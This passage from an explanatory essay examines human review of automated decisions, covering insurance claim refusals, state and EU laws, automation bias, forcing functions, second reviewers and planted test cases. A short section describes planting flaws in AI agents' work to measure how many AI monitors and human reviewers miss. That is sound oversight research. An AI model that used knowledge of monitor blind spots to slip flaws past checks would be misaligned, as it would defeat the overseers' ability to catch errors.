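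The definition is stricter than the word "solely" alone, but decisions that meet it now face fewer restrictions. The old rule banned solely automated decisions, with a few exceptions. The new one generally allows them, but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest it. A British insurer could therefore let software refuse a claim for a damaged kitchen and bring in a human only if the customer objects. The insurer has less reason to hire a clerk just to sign refusals, but if a customer doesn't object, a human may never look at her claim.

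Several American states have passed narrower laws about health insurers that refuse to pay for care. Each of those below is in force.

| State | Rule for refusing care | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed physician or other competent professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances | January 2025 |
| Texas | An automated system may not make the refusal, even in part | September 2025 |
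| Maryland | An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska | An AI tool may not be the sole basis for a refusal on grounds of medical necessity | January 2026 |
| Arizona | A medical director must review the case and exercise independent medical judgement | July 2026 |

Nebraska's wording has the same weakness as Article 22, because an insurer can add a second basis that barely affects the decision. California and Arizona describe what the reviewer has to do, which gives a patient something more definite to challenge. But a physician who is paid to clear a queue of cases can still sign off on each one without reading it. These laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, the programme in the nH Predict lawsuit, because federal law overrides them.

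American law on dismissals is less settled. California's ban on firing decisions made only by AI isn't in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first version, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025, and an ordinary California statute passed in 2026 takes effect in January 2027 at the earliest. The vetoed bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to gather other evidence, such as personnel files or colleagues' views.

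California's privacy regulator has written rules that cover significant decisions about employment, including dismissals, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Companies that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. To stay outside the rules, a company needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The clerk who takes forty seconds would fail at least the second requirement. Like Article 22, the rules give companies an incentive to involve a human, but here a company has to provide a real reviewer to benefit.

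### Green's survey of 41 policies

These definitions assume that a reviewer with enough knowledge and authority will improve the decision. Green questions this. He collected 41 documents on human oversight of algorithms that governments use: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the kind of oversight they called for.

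| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

None of the seven documents that ask for meaningful input defines it precisely. Green finds three recurring elements in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

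His first objection is that people can't reliably do this, and that training doesn't fully solve the problem. His second, which would hold even if reviewers were better, is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and then moves the blame from the leaders who adopted it to the employee who used it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis* shows how oversight can be used to justify a doubtful system. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if the score may change sentences, the court should have examined whether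 it was good enough.

His example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective made a serious mistake, but other people had decided to give detectives such an unreliable tool.

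Green wants agencies to publish a written justification before they use such a system. An agency would have to show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as police facial recognition, which he thinks governments should ban. It would also have to show that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement. If people are to oversee the system, the agency would need evidence from experiments that they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It would also need a plan to keep measuring after launch.

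In a second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. There are precedents for this. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Some later evidence is more favourable to human reviewers than Green's survey. In Grimon and Mills's trial, children had fewer injuries when child-welfare teams could see a risk score. That doesn't count against Green's proposal, because he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence. A stronger objection is that while an agency gathers evidence, he would leave the decision to humans alone in most doubtful cases, though nobody required them to show that they decide well either. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, so a cautious agency could keep the worse method. It would be fairer to test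 the existing process by the same standard.

Reviewers may become complacent only after months of use, so later monitoring is at least as important as the first test. The proposal covers only government, so a private insurer could adopt a fraud score without asking anybody unless lawmakers extended the proposal to companies.

### The right to be heard

Someone could accept all of Green's evidence and still want a human in the decision, because even a flawed reviewer can hear people out. A person about to lose their income should be able to tell their side to somebody who has to listen, just as a defendant may speak in court whether or not this makes verdicts more accurate.

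This is a good argument for giving the customer a hearing, but a weak one for having someone merely sign off on the decision. The clerk who approves a refusal in forty seconds never speaks to the customer. Worse, if the clerk's approval counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the customer loses the right under Article 22 to demand human intervention and contest the result. This is another reason it made sense for the Amsterdam court to consider whether Uber had talked to its drivers.

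Green notes that hearings held after the decision leave it to the person harmed to act, and that many people don't know they can or can't wait that long. Google had Mark's explanation of his son's photographs and rejected his appeal anyway. A right to be heard is worth much more if the hearing comes before the account is closed and the person hearing the case can keep it open.

### What would prove that a review was real

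Outsiders will find it very hard to prove that a person rather than a machine really made a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a single case will rarely show automation bias, and that testing a review process experimentally for a lawsuit would usually be too slow and expensive.

People may disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats it as unfair if women's selection rate falls below 80 percent of men's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer's reviewer might reasonably see nothing wrong. European courts have relied less on such statistics and more on context, so they might apply a third standard. An investigator has to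 choose one of these standards before saying that the reviewer missed something.

Who has the burden of proof therefore matters. Under the GDPR, the organisation must be able to show that it follows the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness, so Uber's lack of evidence counted against it. The families suing UnitedHealth were in a weaker position because they needed a court order to obtain the documents that might show how the company had made its decisions.

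Laux and Ruschemeier expect that expert witnesses will have to judge a human review by the conditions in which it was done, for instance by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. At the insurer, an expert would want to know when the clerk opened the invoice and the photographs, whether the clerk recorded a view before seeing the score, and whether the clerk rang the customer. Reasons written before the refusal was sent would be stronger evidence than reasons written after a complaint. The expert would also need to know the clerk's qualifications and daily targets, and what happened when clerks overrode the software. If managers reversed every override, the clerk had no power to change the decision, however careful the notes were.

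Such records can expose a nominal review more easily than they can prove a real one. If a clerk refused 90 claims in an hour and never opened an attachment, the log is easy to interpret. But a clerk can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, or paste the same reasons into every refusal. Cross-checks help, because notes that mention the plumber's undated invoice are hard to write without having seen it, and a telephone record shows that a call took place.

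The records also need to be kept until someone asks for them. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short, since the Amsterdam appeal ruling alone came two years after the lower court's. An insurer that deletes its logs after six months could comply with that minimum and still have no logs to show a customer who sues a year after being refused.

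## Ways of organising review, and what they achieve

Complete logs can show that a clerk spent ten minutes on a claim, but an insurer also has to arrange the work so that the clerk catches mistakes in that time. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The report lists false assumptions that organisations often make, including that software will hand over the cases it can't handle, that staff will judge independently after seeing its answer, and that anyone with the right to override it will feel free to do so.

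Organisations also use reviewers to make up for poor software. EDPS gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch these, but many doctors lacked the time or didn't understand the system well enough to challenge it.

The EDPS wants reviewers to have enough time, decent working conditions and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments set in medicine in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But the warning in the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues didn't improve anyone's choices, so an insurer shouldn't rely on training alone.

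### Judging the case before seeing the output

The insurer could hide the fraud score until the clerk has read the file and recorded a view. Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

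Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. They compared three forcing designs with two designs that simply explained the AI's recommendations, and with no AI at all. People followed wrong recommendations less often with the forcing designs than with explanations, but they still followed some. They also tended to perform better with the designs they liked less. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so an employer can't assume that the designs will help all its reviewers equally.

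Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. In the heart-sound trial, doctors who answered first still abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own first estimates only slightly more weight than an AI's when combining the two, and the AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure.

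People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer could cling to a wrong first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their conclusion, their evidence and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the AI's answer appears. It leaves open whether this would protect them from bad advice or make them defend their own mistakes.

Recording a first view is useful even if it doesn't change the final decision. The insurer can count how often clerks abandon their first answer and, when the correct answer later becomes known, check whether they were right to. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal to have radiologists write down their impression before they see the AI's, and to use the disagreements to teach them.

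The main drawback is the time it takes, because the clerk has to read the whole file. At ten minutes each, 1,000 claims take about 167 hours. An insurer that can't spare that much time could hide the score on a random tenth of claims, which would at least show how its clerks judge claims without it.

### Sending reviewers fewer cases

Another option is to send reviewers only the cases where they are likely to help. Usually the system handles the cases it is confident about and refers the rest. This saves the most work when its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, the first needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the second 29.6 percent, presumably because the second was better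 at recognising which of its answers might be wrong.

A system can also be wrong when it reports high confidence, and the EDPS warns that many systems can't reliably assess the limits of their own abilities. It therefore makes sense to refer some cases for reasons other than low confidence. The insurer could send a clerk every claim from a new homeowner, or every claim where two documents conflict, because a telephone call might settle the matter. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that appointing competent reviewers isn't enough if the wrong outputs reach them, though it didn't test any reviewers.

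Choosing cases carefully also makes it easier to limit how many each person handles. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to misjudge.

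The time a case needs depends on the question. The EDPS notes that a person can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is breaking the law. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the value of extra checks by having an AI reviewer look for planted errors in figures from company accounts. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48 percent with three lines and all of them with nine. People may do better or worse, but a clerk who has time to open only one document will also miss errors in the others.

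A limit on reviewers' caseload requires a rule for the cases left over. If the insurer wants to refuse 1,200 claims a week and a clerk reviews 15 an hour, the work takes 80 hours, or two full-time clerks. At six claims an hour, it takes 200 hours, or five clerks. If the insurer keeps only two, they would leave 720 claims unread each week. The insurer could make those customers wait, refuse them without review or pay them. Paying protects honest customers, but fraudsters who learned of the rule would have a reason to overload the queue with claims.

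Some actions must happen faster than a competent reviewer can judge them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, argues that such actions don't belong in an approval queue and that people should instead set limits beforehand on what the system may do.

### Adding a second reviewer

The EDPS describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", under which two people examine the same case. They work either in parallel, without seeing each other's answers, or in sequence, with one checking the other's decision.

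If two clerks each catch 60 percent of wrong refusals, work in parallel, and make independent misses, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. Together they catch 84 percent, which is 24 percentage points more than one clerk alone. If the second clerk instead sees the first one's approval, tends to trust it, and finds only a fifth of the errors the first one missed, the pair catches 60 + 8 = 68 percent. The gain is then only 8 points, though the insurer still pays a second person.

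Working in sequence also has an advantage, because the second clerk can question the first one's reasoning. The insurer could get both this check and an independent judgement by having the second clerk record a view before reading the first one's notes.

Like a second detector, a second reviewer also raises more false alarms. Sending disagreements to a third person would reduce these, at further expense.

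The 84 percent figure is also optimistic, because both clerks usually read the same incomplete file. A second Google moderator looking at Mark's photographs of his son wouldn't have known about the nurse's request either. Each reviewer may also leave the hard work to the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found this risk in an arrangement with two official overseers. Separate signed notes would at least show what each person had checked.

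### Written reasons, freedom to override and appeals

If clerks have to write a reason only when they override the software, agreeing is quicker. Requiring a reason for both decisions removes that advantage. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites research finding that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to explain why they accept or reject it. But it also warns that too much interruption adds to the mental load and can make people perform worse.

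Writing reasons for 1,200 refusals a week takes 40 hours at two minutes each. A specific question on the form, such as "Which document shows that the damage happened before the policy began?", would discourage stock answers. A clerk who can't name a document would have reason to look at the claim again.

Reviewers also need protection when they stop a decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because the managers feared scrutiny from their superiors.

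An insurer could let a clerk's override stand unless a manager reversed it with written reasons. It could also stop linking clerks' pay to how many claims they refuse. These changes would let some fraudulent claims through. The Polish case shows how managers can make a formal power useless, but it doesn't show how many mistakes better protection would prevent.

The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose work EDPS summarises, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be biased or self-interested. Organisations would rotate reviewers, involve several people in decisions, publish tests of how well reviewers perform and let courts examine the results. EDPS cautions that this might still fail in an organisation whose norms are biased.

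An appeal lets the reviewer hear from the person who often knows most about the case. An insurance customer can explain that her plumber never dates his invoices, which no clerk could learn from the file. But appeals correct only the decisions that people challenge. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay 100 customers, of whom 20 appeal and 15 win. Three-quarters of the appeals succeed, but 85 customers are still unpaid.

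A small number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are good. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. It recommends having a different person re-examine the case, and checking how easy the procedure is to use, how long it takes, how often it corrects a decision and whether the same mistake happens again. Speed may matter most to someone who depends on a benefit to buy food, and an agency could keep paying the benefit until it has decided the appeal.

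### Reviewing as a job

Someone has to do the reviewing every week, often for years. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and described what the assistant should have done differently. Most found the work repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

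After about two months, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues and send messages to students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had written. The tutors most valued the filter and the contact with colleagues, but still doubted that their work mattered. The researchers concluded that a better interface can't resolve this doubt if reviewers never see the effects of their corrections.

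The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant ought to do. One tutor noticed that they had seen opposite problems in two conversations. A screen can reveal such disagreements, but someone in charge has to set the standard.

Letting reviewers choose their cases could make the job more bearable, but they might pick the most interesting conversations and miss serious mistakes in the dull ones. An employer could let reviewers choose some cases and assign the rest at random.

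The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, and the study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Bored reviewers probably miss more, but an employer who improves the job still has to test whether the review improves too.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

Many organisations can easily count how often reviewers agree with the software. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit cited by EDPS found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show how carefully officers judged each case.

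Two of the insurer's clerks could reach the same override rate in very different ways. Suppose each reviews 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. One clerk reads the files, while the other overrides one recommendation in 20 at random to look busy.

| | Clerk who reads the files | Clerk who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 1,900 (95%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
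| Right recommendations changed | 20 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Mistakes after review | 40 | 190 |

The two clerks have identical agreement rates, but the first removes more than half of the mistakes and the second nearly doubles them. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to override at random.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing a reviewer's override rate with the software's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make mistakes isn't reviewing it. The comparison is reasonable over a long period but unfair over a short one. If the software is wrong in 1 percent of cases, a reviewer's next 100 cases have a 37 percent chance of containing no mistakes.

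#### Planted test cases

Airports use a more direct test called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts images of fictional threats, such as a weapon, into the X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. The screener learns immediately whether they spotted the threat. Since the airport knows where every fictional threat is, it can calculate how many each screener detects.

The insurer could do the same by putting invented claims with wrong recommendations into a clerk's queue. If the clerk catches 120 of 200, the detection rate is 60 percent. Chance affects this figure, because the clerk might have done better or worse on another 200 claims. The usual margin of error is:

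1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) = 0.068

The clerk's true rate is therefore probably 60 percent, give or take about 7 points. With only 50 planted claims, the margin would be about 14 points, and reducing it to 3.4 points would require 800 claims.

Such tests take a while. A clerk who handles 80 claims a day, one in 50 of them planted, will need 125 working days to see 200 planted ones. The insurer can get a figure for a whole team much faster, but should be careful about ranking individuals, because two clerks who score 60 and 66 percent on 200 planted claims may be equally good.

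The test also needs claims with correct recommendations, because a clerk who overrides everything will catch every planted error. The insurer can then measure how often the clerk overrides correct and incorrect recommendations, and put both rates into the override formula to see whether the review reduces mistakes.

A detection rate is informative only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Clerks will easily spot a claim dated 31 February, so a test full of such errors would overstate how well they catch real mistakes. The insurer could reuse real mistakes found on appeal, with the names and details changed. Even these may be too easy, since someone has already caught them.

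Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, by a factor of five if the software makes one in 200 claims and the insurer adds one in 50. Clerks will probably check more carefully as a result, as people do when errors are frequent, so the measured rate would apply only while the tests continued. EDPS recommends planted cases partly because they encourage more careful checking, although it gives no figures for how much they help airport screeners.

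A planted case must not cause harm outside the test. The insurer has to remove the invented claims before it sends letters, and a chatbot company must keep invented threats from reaching the police. Staff should know that tests take place, even if they don't know when.

Some decisions, such as those in child welfare, have no agreed right answer, so an agency can't check reviewers by planting test cases with known answers. It could instead have several social workers judge the same past cases independently and examine where they differ.

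#### Cases that never reach a reviewer

Planting errors in a reviewer's queue doesn't show how many errors an AI monitor misses when it screens work for that queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents before the monitors screen it, and counting how many the monitors and reviewers together fail to catch. If a company plants 200 flaws, the monitors flag 140 and the reviewers catch 84 of those, the reviewers have a detection rate of 60 percent, but the whole process catches only 42 percent.

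To find errors that the detector missed, somebody has to examine unflagged cases. A benefits agency might have 10,000 unflagged payments and investigate 400 of them at random. If eight of the 400 are wrong, this suggests that about 200 of the 10,000 are wrong, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 400. If reviewers also corrected 120 of the 150 wrong payments in the flagged queue, they caught 80 percent of the errors in that queue but only about a third of the estimated 350 errors overall.

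In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of America's food benefits programme, reviewing other cases as well as those an AI had flagged achieved more than perfect review of the flagged cases alone. When reviewers checked only the flagged cases and corrected every real error among them, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When ordinary review of other cases continued as well, 24 met it, even though reviewers corrected only 60 percent of the flagged errors. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions.

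The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds mistakes after the decision has taken effect, and does not help people whose cases are not picked. It recommends samples that cover different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. An agency that samples some groups more heavily has to allow for this when it estimates the total number of mistakes.

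Organisations can also learn from mistakes found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies take random samples of AI-generated work and record whether each defect was found during review, after review or once the product was in use. An insurer could do the same with wrong refusals. The count would still leave out mistakes that nobody discovered.

### When no arrangement of reviewers is enough

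Tests may show that reviewers miss too many mistakes however the organisation arranges their work. The EDPS argues that human oversight can't make a system acceptable if it is scientifically unreliable or violates people's rights. It would reject some uses, such as software that claims to read job applicants' emotions. If the software's readings don't show who would do the job well, studying them more carefully won't help a reviewer. Review can also come too late, as when police release a wrongly identified suspect only after arresting and searching them.

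*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that when AI agents carry out long tasks, people can't reliably catch their errors by reviewing the output alone, and need to supervise the agents while they work. But Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time supervision may not be feasible when many agents interact, and that such systems may need limits set before use. They leave open what an organisation should do where meaningful oversight is impossible.

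The simplest answer is often to limit what the system may do. The insurer could let its software approve claims but never recommend a refusal. Wrong approvals would cost the insurer money, but no customer would have a claim refused because of a fraud score. A company could let an agent draft payments without giving it access to the bank account.

Where the law allows it, an organisation could also automate the decision openly and offer an appeal. This makes sense if tests show that reviewers don't reduce mistakes, and any mistakes are small and easy to reverse. For a £40 claim over a lost parcel, the insurer could tell the customer that software made the decision and that a person with the authority to pay the claim will look at any appeal within two days. This is more honest than having a clerk sign the refusal in forty seconds, and the clerk's time would be better spent on appeals. But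 it would be a bad way to make a decision that determines whether someone can afford food this week, because even a quick appeal may come too late.

Some decisions are better made without software. If a mistake would do grave and lasting harm, and a reviewer can find it only by redoing the whole analysis, the software saves little work and may bias the reviewer towards a wrong answer. Green proposes that agencies leave such decisions to their staff unless they can show that review works. An agency that does this should still test its staff with planted cases, because people also make mistakes without software.
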